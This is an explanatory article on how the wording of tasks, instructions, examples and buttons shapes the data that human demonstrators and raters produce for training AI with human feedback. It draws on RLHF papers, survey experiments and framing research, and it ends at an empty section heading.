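# How task wording and interface labels shape the behaviors that human demonstrators and raters consider when training AI

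## How human feedback is collected and where wording enters

Human feedback is information that people provide to train an AI system how to behave. Some people write replies for a chatbot to imitate, and others compare or score the replies it produces. Developers came to depend on this data because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to any given request, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. The best-known method that uses it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

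People give most human feedback through web pages, and contractors do much of this work. A *demonstrator* produces behavior for a model to imitate, for example by writing an ideal reply or steering a robot. A *rater* compares, scores or labels behavior from a model or another person. The *instrument*, a term from survey research, is everything they see while working, from the task title to the buttons. Its wording can affect which behaviors they think of and how they judge them, and therefore what the model learns to do from the data.

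### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

OpenAI used all three kinds of feedback around InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. The company hired about 40 contractors. As demonstrators, they received a prompt (the text a user types in) and wrote the reply they thought the model should give. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts to make the demonstrators' replies more probable continuations. This kind of training uses only replies that demonstrators thought of writing. The contractors had also written most of the prompts, because customers at the time seldom sent the older model plain instructions.

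For comparisons, raters ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs OpenAI trained a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to reply y on prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is then assumed to be

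σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices raters made, by minimizing the average of −log σ(gap) over all pairs, where the gap is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score. When two replies have equal scores, the model gives each even odds of being preferred. A reply with a gap of 1 in its favor has about a 73% chance, and one with a gap of 2 has about 88%. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change these probabilities, so OpenAI shifted the scale to give the demonstrators' own replies an average score of zero.

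In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a reply to a new prompt and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm then shifts the chatbot toward higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model's score replaces the rater's judgment, so the raters' interpretation of the question also affects the scores of replies they never read.

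Anthropic used a simpler arrangement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Raters chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

Scores and labels apply to one reply at a time. OpenAI's raters scored each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used this data mainly to evaluate models, but developers can also use such data to train a model to predict the scores or labels of new items. Scores can also be converted into comparisons. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes pairing the highest-scored reply with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Lambert says developers commonly train on rankings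 and keep ratings as supplementary information.

### The parts of the instrument

The name of the task may be the first wording a worker sees. Anthropic had a "playground" task for helpfulness and a "red team" task for harm. The red-team instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and the text below explained that the company had designed the assistant to be helpful and that the worker's goal was to make it misbehave. OpenAI instead told its raters that the replies were meant to help a user with a task, and that they had to check that the replies were helpful, truthful and harmless.

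The two companies differed most in their instructions. OpenAI explained each of its three *criteria* (named qualities on which people judge behavior) and listed sample behaviors. Bai and colleagues largely let raters use their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmfulness", hoping that a variety of views would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Their raters saw basic instructions in a pop-up window, with a link to a longer page of worked examples. One example shows a user who has just bought a dog and wants to introduce it to the cat, followed by several candidate replies, each with a verdict and a reason.

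Wording also enters through the question raters answer, which names the criterion they judge by. Anthropic's helpfulness raters had to pick the "more helpful and honest" reply, and its red-team raters the more harmful one. Both were closed questions, which have a fixed list of answers, so the answer options are part of the wording too. OpenAI encouraged ties between replies of similar quality. Anthropic offered a row of eight buttons running from one reply to the other, with no midpoint, and told raters to press one near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad. It then discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and treated the rest as wins and losses, ignoring how strong each preference was.

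Layout affects which of these words people read. OpenAI's screen showed one reply with a rating scale and a column of yes-or-no questions beside it, and raters ranked the replies afterwards. A few of the questions had a question mark that led to further explanation. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) report in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they believe they already understand the concept. If raters behave like survey respondents, few may open a definition of "helpful" placed behind a link, because nearly everyone believes they understand the word. Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether clearer wording or a lower reading level improves labels, and Lambert calls interface design for preference data more an art than a science.

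What workers are told can also change during a project. OpenAI rewrote its instructions over time and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers sent their regular workers a list of things to try on the model, including asking it who it was and whether it had a family. Messages like these prompt people to consider particular behaviors, just as the official instructions do.

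### Four steps from question to button

A labeling page looks much like a web survey, and survey researchers have a standard account of what happens when someone answers a question. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, name its four steps:

1. **Comprehension:** the person works out what the question asks and what the answer options mean.
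2. **Retrieval:** they search memory for anything relevant.
3. **Judgment:** they combine what they have found into an answer of their own.
4. **Response:** they fit that answer to the options on offer, and may alter it, for instance to keep something sensitive to themselves.

People skip steps, especially when the task is long, and settle for the first acceptable answer. They also return to earlier steps, since reading the answer options can make them reinterpret the question or remember something they had missed.

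Unlike survey respondents, raters usually judge something other than themselves, and they do so repeatedly. The four steps still help to separate three effects of wording that are easy to confuse.

At retrieval, wording can change which options come to mind. The options a person thinks of before choosing form their *consideration set*, which is usually far smaller than the set of available options. At comprehension, wording can change what a criterion means to the person applying it. Survey researchers distinguish between a question's words and its *construct*, the quality the question is supposed to measure. OpenAI first asked raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but answering required too much guesswork about how people would eventually use the text. The company kept harm as the construct but replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the reply denigrated a protected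 class. At response, wording can change which answer a person records without changing their opinion of the replies.

If the instructions rank the criteria, for instance by putting harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, the ranking is best treated as part of what "better" means, so judgment doesn't need a separate entry.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that raters have firm preferences which bad wording then distorts. They point to sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered without holding an opinion, built preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and read identical questions differently. In two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result concerns unstable answers in general and does not isolate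 the effect of wording. But when people form a preference only as they answer, the wording of the question helps shape it.

### One comparison under two words

A hypothetical example shows the three effects separately. A user asks a chatbot to write a letter to their landlord about the heating. In one reply, the chatbot asks whether the heating is off or just weak and when the problem started, and promises to write the letter once the user answers. The other reply is a finished letter that says the heating has been off for two weeks and demands a repair within seven days, both details the chatbot made up. A rater chooses between the replies twice, first when asked "Which reply is more helpful?" and then when asked "Which reply is more complete?"

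The wording of a label can affect what comes to a rater's mind. "Helpful" may lead her to picture what the tenant does next, which is either to answer the question and get an accurate letter or to send the finished letter with false claims in it. "Complete" may instead make her think of the parts of a letter (an address, a complaint, a request, a deadline) and not of the next turn in the conversation. She may also think of a reply that is not on the screen, such as a letter with blanks for the missing facts, and mark both replies down against it. The effect on demonstrators is more drastic, because someone asked to write a "complete" reply may never think of asking a question, and the resulting data look exactly like those of a person who considered asking and decided against it. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that the demonstrator considered asking will treat the missing question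 as a rejected option.

A rater who has thought of all these things under either word still has to decide what the word means. "Helpful" could mean doing the work requested or leaving the user better off, and the published instructions differ in emphasis here. OpenAI listed asking for clarification as helpful behavior when an instruction is too confusing. In Anthropic's dog-and-cat example, a reply that asks the user to describe the pets in more detail is rated poorly, because the assistant can start helping without the description. The two rules are compatible because both depend on whether the question is necessary, but a rater who remembers only one could easily conclude that questions are good or that they waste time. "Complete" is also ambiguous. If it means having all the parts of a letter, the finished letter is the more complete reply. If it means leaving the user nothing to fix,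 the letter's two invented facts make it the less complete one, though the reply with no letter is hardly better.

Finally, suppose the rater's understanding is also settled, and she would rather receive the clarifying question. If she is asked which reply is more complete, she may truthfully choose the letter, and the dataset will then show a win for the reply she likes less. If she finds the two about equal, her recorded answer depends on the buttons available. She can record a tie if the screen offers one. On Anthropic's eight-button scale, she would have to lean one way, and the developers would later discard her answer as too weak. With only two buttons, her near-indifference would be recorded as a full preference.

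The three effects need different fixes. A better definition of "helpful" will not remind a rater of a forgotten option, and a tie button will not help a rater who has misunderstood the criterion. But the effects look identical in the data, which show only which reply won. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the clarifying question over the letter under "helpful", and 30 of 100 do under "complete". A reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score the question about 0.41 above the letter in the first case (the natural logarithm of 60/40) and about 0.85 below it in the second. Reinforcement learning would push the chatbot toward asking in the first case and away from it in the second, and no one could tell from the two scores which of the three effects had caused the difference.

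### How little is public

Almost nobody outside the companies can check what wording current raters see. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets of this kind are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Access is limited partly for commercial reasons. Developers buy much of this data from specialist vendors, the two sides agree on long instruction documents that cover many corner cases and priorities, and the default contract often forbids the developer to release the results.

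Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which covers the instructions a developer gives to the people who generate its data. The companies averaged 31% on the 12 indicators about acquiring data, which include that one. IBM met all 12, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data in the previous edition but not for Llama 4. In the 2024 edition, some of the companies' new disclosures about data labor were that they used none, so a good score does not necessarily mean that outsiders can read a company's instructions.

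In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, using ten questions about how their makers chose objectives and collected preferences. For GPT and Claude, nearly all the detail on annotation comes from the two 2022 papers. OpenAI's later reports add almost nothing on how it selects or prepares its raters, and Anthropic's add little beyond the fact that it uses data-work platforms. The evidence about real instruments is therefore several years old and incomplete. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed comes from their final evaluations, in which raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but raters had been told to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data.

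## What surveys and laboratory experiments show about wording

Few outsiders can rerun a company's labeling task with different wording, but survey researchers have run experiments of this kind since at least 1940. In their main method, the *split-ballot experiment*, they write two versions of a question, give each respondent one at random, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. The method's main limit, as Kalton and Schuman (1982) note in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, is that it usually shows that two wordings produce different answers without showing which wording is better, because researchers can't check an opinion against a record as they could a salary.

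### Lists of answers

The evidence closest to the problem of forgotten options comes from comparing closed questions with *open questions*, which people answer in their own words. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. Some voters heard a list of five issues in random order and could volunteer another, while the rest got no list. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of those who heard the list chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Among voters who heard the list, 8% gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of the others.

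Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got a starker result in the 1970s when they asked people what they most prefer in a job. Some people chose from a list, and others answered in their own words. The list offered high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Kalton and Schuman give the figures. Income and job security were about equally popular with and without the list. But 17.2% of people chose advancement from the list, while only 1.8% of open answers mentioned promotion. From the list, 59.1% chose accomplishment, while 21.3% of open answers fell into the nearest category, stimulating work. All but 1% of the people who saw the list chose from it, yet nearly 60% of open answers were things it left out, such as pleasant work, good conditions or simply liking the job.

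A badly chosen list might explain this, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new one from the open answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the answers people gave unprompted, and the two forms still gave different percentages for the options they shared.

Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested an extreme case in a 1987 article in *Science*. When they asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country, only 2% or 3% of respondents named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Another group saw those four answers as a list, with an invitation to name something else if they preferred, and about 60% chose one of the four. The article also reports that, when asked about the most important events and changes of the previous half-century, about 30% of respondents picked the invention of the computer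 from a list, while fewer than 2% volunteered it in response to an open question.

Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, cite the computer result as a sign that answer options change how people interpret a question. A respondent may have thought of the computer but dismissed it, assuming that the pollster wanted wars and assassinations. The percentages would be the same whether respondents forgot the computer or dismissed it, so an open-closed comparison can't show which happened.

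Other findings isolate the effect on memory better. Schaeffer and Presser report that when a question includes examples to clarify a concept, people concentrate on those examples when searching their memories. People who hear "health practitioners" may think only of physicians and leave out a visit to a nurse. A checklist that asks about each kind of event separately elicits more reports than one question with examples, probably because recognizing something is easier than recalling it. However, people also start to report events from outside the period in question. Pew Research Center has found that after respondents answer a closed question, they are much more likely to mention ideas from it when answering a later open question on the same topic. The open question doesn't restrict their answers, so the closed question must have changed what they thought of or what they considered relevant.

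A demonstrator facing an empty text box is like a survey respondent answering an open question, while a rater can choose only from the replies on the screen. Adding a box for "neither, a better reply would be..." may not help much. In *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2009), Krosnick and Presser conclude that an "other" option is generally ineffective because people tend to keep to the choices in front of them. They add that if a list leaves out answers many people would have volunteered, even the order of the listed answers by popularity can change.

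### Blind spots of open questions

Open questions are not neutral either. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, far fewer people named crime as the most important problem facing the nation when the question was open than when it came with a list of answers that included crime. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people who answered the open version ruled crime out because they thought of it as a local problem. If so, they misunderstood the question, and the list made clear that crime counted as a national problem.

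The wording of an open question can also change the answers greatly. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested a question that Gallup introduced in the 1930s and that has appeared in more than 450 surveys since 1950. They randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions in an online survey and counted the first problem each person wrote down.

| What respondents had to name | Economy or unemployment | Environment or global warming |
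|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 people compared the top and bottom versions and found nearly the same shift. Mentions of the economy fell from 54% to 16%, and mentions of the environment rose from 2% to 21%. An online experiment with 3,486 volunteers tested twelve versions to find out which words mattered. Replacing "important" with "serious" in the traditional question only reduced mentions of the economy from 51% to 46%, and mentions of the environment stayed at 1%.

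The four questions cover different things, and someone who worries about jobs this year and the climate this century can truthfully answer each one differently. Yeager and colleagues recommend asking more than one version for that reason. It is a mistake to treat the traditional question as a measure of what Americans care about in general, as a *New York Times* article did when it concluded from such answers that the economy was the issue most on people's minds. A developer could make the same mistake with demonstrations. A thousand replies to "Write the best answer for this user" show what people think of under that instruction, and they may not think to include a warning about next year.

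Open questions also have practical faults. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that the share of people who skip them ranges from 3% to just over 50% on the center's own panel. Someone also has to sort the answers into categories and can misread them. A closed question may also classify people better. In the two follow-up job experiments, people with less education chose job security from the list more often, a pattern missing from the open answers. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that the closed form is sometimes more valid in cases like this.

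In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found experimentally that people's open answers do, on balance, reflect the concerns that matter to them, so these answers are more than passing thoughts. This result is compatible with the computer experiment, because people can mention things they care about and still leave out others they care about just as much.

Schuman and Scott concluded from their own experiments that researchers should give up hope of measuring "preferences in an absolute sense or even the absolute ranking of preferences", whichever question form they use, and should instead study changes over time and differences between groups. Moore (2012) quotes this conclusion in *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)*. Eleanor Singer, another survey researcher, objected in 1988 that this approach was hardly safer, because a trend still depends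 on the particular question asked. Schuman replied that in hundreds of experiments, relationships had held up much better than raw percentages. He had softened his position by the time he wrote *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* (2012), where he rejected both "survey fundamentalism", which takes percentages as literal truth, and "survey cynicism", which holds that clever wording can produce any result an investigator likes.

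A reward model learns from the share of people who chose one answer over another under a single wording, which is the kind of number Schuman trusted least. If Schuman was right, a developer who asks the same question about two chatbots can trust the difference between their percentages more than either percentage alone. Singer's objection still applies, because a question worded so that raters prefer long replies will give the wordier chatbot an advantage every time.

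### The same options in different words

Wording can change answers even when respondents don't have to think of an option themselves. In the classic survey example, from 1940, the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy and others whether it should allow them. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which covers Schuman and Presser's collected experiments, reports that 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them. Schuman and Presser repeated the test once in 1974 and twice in 1976. Americans had become more tolerant by then, but the gap remained, with about 20% who would forbid the speeches and about 45% who would not allow them. Because the questions were assigned at random, roughly a quarter of the public must have been unwilling either to forbid the speeches or to allow them.

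The effect isn't universal. Effortmark reports a similar gap for cigarette advertising on television but none between "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy", which look at least as different in tone. The Dutch researcher Bregje Holleman ran a long series of forbid/allow experiments, published in 2000, and found that the asymmetry usually appears, but not always. Psych Web's *Other Problems with Polls* describes a *New York Times*/CBS News poll in which wording did affect responses about abortion. Only 29% of respondents supported a constitutional amendment "prohibiting abortions", but 50% of the same people later supported one "protecting the life of the unborn child". Even experts can't reliably tell beforehand which words will matter. Schuman once had supporters and opponents of using pound animals in medical research write a survey together. They couldn't agree on the wording of two questions,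 so he tested both sides' versions. The wording made little difference for one question but clearly changed the result for the other.

Psychologists call this kind of result a *framing effect*, after a 1981 article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both programs save 200 people on average, but 72% of the group chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programs, described by how many people would die. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

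A reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score the certain program 0.94 above the gamble under the first description and 1.27 below it under the second. The participants saw both options in full, so a longer list or a better reminder would not have changed their choices.

Both experiments have replicated well. In 2014, Richard Klein and many colleagues repeated them in the first "Many Labs" project, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The disease problem produced an effect about half the original size, and the forbid/allow effect was larger than in 1940. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, checked two other effects from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Adding a "don't know" option and rewriting an agree-disagree statement had both changed answers in 1974, and generally did again in 1982.

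Researchers disagree about what the disease problem proves. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the two descriptions are not equivalent, so the participants were not inconsistent. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the programs were described as saving or losing "exactly" that many people. Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin removed the ambiguity in their own experiments and still found the effect. The dispute matters for labeling because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but not a preference that depends on the description.

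### Names for games, moves and objects

Laboratory experiments on names are a closer match for task titles and button labels. Several use the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play several rounds of this game under one of two names. About two-thirds of the American students cooperated in the "Community Game" and only about one-third did in the "Wall Street Game", although the rules and payoffs were identical. People who knew the students had predicted who would cooperate and who would defect, but the game's name predicted players' choices far better than those reputations did. In a second experiment, with Israeli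 pilots and their instructors, the name again had far more influence than the people making the predictions expected.

This result supports a worry about task titles, such as Anthropic's "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", because the people who write them are likely to underestimate their influence. However, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2012 that a "Community Game" drew more cooperation than a "Stock Market Game" when both players moved at once, and that the difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. This suggests that players mainly used the name to predict each other's moves. A rater usually has no other player to predict, so the two-to-one ratio in the Stanford experiment is a poor estimate of how a new title would affect labels.

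In 2007, Chen-Bo Zhong, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Keith Murnighan found that players cooperated more when their moves had descriptive labels such as "cooperate" than when they had neutral letters. A button's label can therefore convey a judgment. A rater choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" may respond differently from one choosing between "A" and "B", even if the instructions define the two pairs identically.

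The candle problem is a good laboratory model of a demonstrator's work because people have to come up with a solution themselves. They get a candle, some matches and a box full of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people get stuck because they see the box only as a container for the tacks. In 1966 Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg showed that people solve the problem faster when the box has its own label than when only the tacks are labeled. Everyone could see the box and was free to use it, and the label didn't show them how, but it made them see the box as a separate object they could use.

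This is one old puzzle with one correct answer, while most demonstration tasks have neither a single solution nor a trick to discover. Still, it shows that a label can affect whether people find an option at all. The game experiments can't show this because they always present both moves.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have offered three main explanations for results like these. More than one can be true of the same experiment, but they lead to different predictions.

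One explanation is that words act as memory cues. If so, wording should matter most when there are many possible answers and people have to produce them unaided. It should matter little for options that everyone thinks of anyway, and not at all once everyone has considered the same full set. This fits the job experiment, where people valued income equally often with and without a list but seemed to need the reminder to think of advancement. Anything that makes people search their memory longer should also help, even if it adds no content. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which interviewers asked either "What health problems have you had in the past year?" or a longer version that announced the topic first. People reported more health problems when asked the longer version.

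Memory for reasons might explain the disease problem and the forbid/allow gap, which memory for options can't. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) propose that most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons to favor one side or the other, on most issues and answer with whichever are most accessible at that moment. The question itself makes some of them more accessible. In a Pew poll from January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. Respondents presumably already knew that soldiers die in wars, but many evidently gave it little weight until the question mentioned it.

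Another explanation is that people use the wording to infer what the asker wants. In the early 1960s the psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term *demand characteristics* for the unspoken cues that research participants use to work out how they are supposed to respond. If such inferences drive wording effects, the effects should shrink when people already know the asker's purpose or learn that a coin toss picked the wording. They should also appear when a change in wording gives people information without reminding them of anything. In an example from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, quoted by Psych Web, 34% of a representative sample reported high success in life on a scale from −5 to 5, but only 13% did on a scale from 0 to 10. Both scales have eleven points, but people probably took −5 to mean failure and 0 to mean only an absence of success.

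Raters have more reason than survey respondents to guess what the asker wants, because the asker pays them and may reject their work. Raters who skip steps in working out an answer may also search the wording for one that is, as Krosnick and Presser describe it, easy to choose and easy to defend. Harder tasks and lower motivation make this more likely.

The remaining explanation is that people often have no preference until they are asked for one. Paul Slovic set out this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), drawing on experiments with gambles that he and Sarah Lichtenstein had begun decades earlier. In these experiments, people compared a bet that offered a good chance of a small prize with one that offered a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. Slovic's explanation is that people pay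 more attention to the size of the prize when they set a price, and to the odds when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result in 1979 but reproduced it.

If people construct their preferences, wording should affect their answers even when they have seen all the options and understood them correctly. The same person should also rank things differently when asked to choose than when asked to score. This matters for AI feedback because developers sometimes convert scores into comparisons, assuming that raters would have made the same choices if asked to compare. Answers should also change when people face the same question twice. In a 1980 American panel reported by Zaller and Feldman, people answered the same questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer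 both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Some of the others may have changed their minds, but longer panels suggest that most such changes are random.

Zaller and Feldman cite work by Jon Krosnick and Schuman in which wording and question order affected all types of respondents, including sophisticated ones. This counts against a natural prediction of the construction account, that people who know and care about an issue have settled views and so are harder to move. Expert raters may therefore bring better knowledge to a question and still be influenced by its wording and order.

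What better wording can achieve depends on which explanation applies. A developer might find wording that recovers what raters really think if the problem is that they forget options or misread the asker. But if raters form their preferences as they answer, some questions have no existing opinion to recover, and whoever writes the instructions partly decides which reasons count.

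## Instructions and examples given to people who produce behavior

Wording can limit demonstrators more than it limits raters, because demonstrators have to think of every reply themselves. Their nearest source of ideas is the instruction sheet they have just read.

A common behavior can disappear when people work from written task descriptions. Brøseth (2006), in *The influence of written task descriptions in Wizard of Oz experiments*, compared two sets of phone calls about buses in Trondheim, Norway. The first set was 106 ordinary calls that the public made to the city's bus information line in 1996. Researchers collected the second set in 2003 and 2004 to help them design a spoken information system. They used a *Wizard of Oz* setup, in which callers believe they are talking to a computer while a hidden person does part of its work. Each of 64 students and staff made three calls from written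 scenarios, most of which gave a place of departure, a place of arrival and a time. In the public's opening requests, bus numbers were the third most common kind of information, almost as common as the destination. None of the opening requests in the 192 scenario calls included a bus number.

The scenarios never mentioned bus numbers, but at least some participants knew they could use them. Participants mentioned them three times later in the calls, when they were unhappy with the computer's answer. Participants also tended to follow the order of the sheet. When they gave a place of departure, they put it first 72% of the time, compared with 42% for the public. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the public were talking to a human about their own trips and so were more likely to know which bus they wanted. Brøseth noted that settling the question would require calls to a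 computer without ready-made scenarios.

### Instruction bias in 14 benchmarks

The largest study of this effect, *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), examined 14 English *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions for training and testing language models. The benchmarks' creators had hired online workers to write the material. The instructions usually contained a short description of the task and several examples, about eight on average. The researchers suspected that workers picked up patterns from these examples and repeated them too often in the data, an effect they named *instruction bias*.

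To find the patterns, the researchers read each set of examples and looked for repeated sequences of two or more words. They merged sequences that had similar meanings or shared most of their words, then kept the most frequent one as the benchmark's dominant pattern. MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, had three examples about the duration of events, and all three contained "how long did". The researchers widened this pattern to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "does". They then searched the finished benchmark for matches.

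On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's examples followed its dominant pattern, and so did 60.5% of the items that workers wrote. The averages cover a wide range:

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Share of examples | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (durations) | "How long did..." | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many yards...", "How many points..." and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name..." and similar | 36.4% | 60% |
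| CosmosQA | "What is...", "What might..." and similar | 87.5% | 38.4% |
| HybridQA | "Which is...", "Which did..." and similar | 29.4% | 15.1% |

In Quoref and four other benchmarks, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. These benchmarks had relatively many examples, so adding examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

The counts alone can't show that the examples caused the patterns. Many English questions begin with "what is" or "what did" regardless of the instructions, and a benchmark's creator and its workers may naturally use the same phrases. Parmar and colleagues replied that people can ask about durations in many ways, such as "for how much time", and that benchmarks for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, each resembling the instructions for that benchmark.

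Their best evidence is a small experiment in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions for two of the tasks, with or without examples. For MC-TACO's duration task, 68% of questions followed the "how long" pattern with examples and 38% without. For Quoref, the shares were 32% and 8%. The students also used about twice as many different patterns when they saw no examples. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that examples narrow what people write and that the benchmark counts exaggerate the effect, since more than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared anyway.

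The researchers then tested how the patterns affected models. They took seven of the benchmarks and scored models from 0 to 100, separately on test items with and without the dominant pattern. When the smaller models trained only on items with the pattern, they averaged 55.9 on test items that had it and 42.2 on those that didn't. When they trained on all the data, the averages were 56.4 and 52.4. Much of the improvement on items without the pattern came from DROP, where the model's score on those items rose from 31.8 to 78.9. Without DROP, the gap between the two kinds of item shrinks only from 8.6 points to 5.2.

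Even after full training, models still do worse on unusual items. This may be because the training data contains fewer of them or because they are harder. Either way, a developer who looks only at the overall score will overestimate how well the model handles the task in general, because workers wrote the test items from the same narrow instructions as the training data.

Parmar and colleagues concluded that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. This was true of Google's T5, whose larger version had a gap of only 1.4 points after full training. It was less clear for BART, whose larger and smaller versions both had a gap of about 5 points.

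### One word in the guidelines

Individual words can also spread from instructions to data. *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) traces the word "like" through CCPE-M, a collection of conversations in which assistants posing as a computer asked people about their taste in films. The assistants' guidelines were 324 words long and used a form of "like" 20 times, in more than half of the sentences. The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of users also said it in their first reply. The wording of the guidelines could therefore influence users who had never read them.

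People discussing films would often say "like" anyway, so Hansen and Søgaard also ran an experiment. They asked online workers to imagine being asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and to write an answer. In the 40 answers collected for each verb, workers were much more likely to use the verb in the question they were given. This supports the idea that the assistant's wording influences the user's, but it doesn't test whether guidelines affect the assistants who read them.

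Next, the researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize sentences in which users stated a preference. It scored 79.1 out of 100 on the original test conversations. They then replaced the verb "like" in the test sentences with four other expressions. "Am out of this world passionate about" lowered the score by 5.3 points, the figure given in the paper's summary. Two other long phrases lowered it by 4 to 5 points, but "love", the most natural substitute, lowered it by only a quarter of a point. The large drops therefore came mainly from phrases that few people would say.

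The score fell by 13.2 points on Reddit comments about films, where "like" was less common. To find out how much of this drop came from the guidelines, Hansen and Søgaard replaced about a fifth of the "likes" in the training data with other expressions and retrained the model. The retrained model lost only half a point on the "out of this world" sentences, but it gained only 1.6 points on the Reddit comments. Most of the drop probably had other causes, such as the difference between spoken interviews and written comments, although replacing more of the "likes" might have recovered more.

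One analysis of instruction order used about 900 conversations about cinema tickets from the Taskmaster-1 dataset. The dataset's creators had used two versions of the guidelines, one listing the film, then the city, then the theater, and the other reversing that order. The film came up before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines listed it first and in 57% when they listed it last. But the theater nearly always came up after the film and the city, even when the guidelines listed it first. The order of instructions seems to matter most when people have no strong habit of their own.

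The models in these studies are old and much smaller than current chatbots. The larger T5 has 770 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A current model would have little trouble recognizing that someone "passionate about" a film likes it, so the test scores are a poor guide to how instruction bias affects models now. The findings about people are less dated, because workers still read instructions and examples before they write. Instruction bias may also affect chatbots more directly, because a chatbot learns to write like its demonstrators, whereas the older models only had to understand the workers' sentences. If most demonstrators open their replies the way the example does, the chatbot will learn to do so too.

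### Why people copy examples

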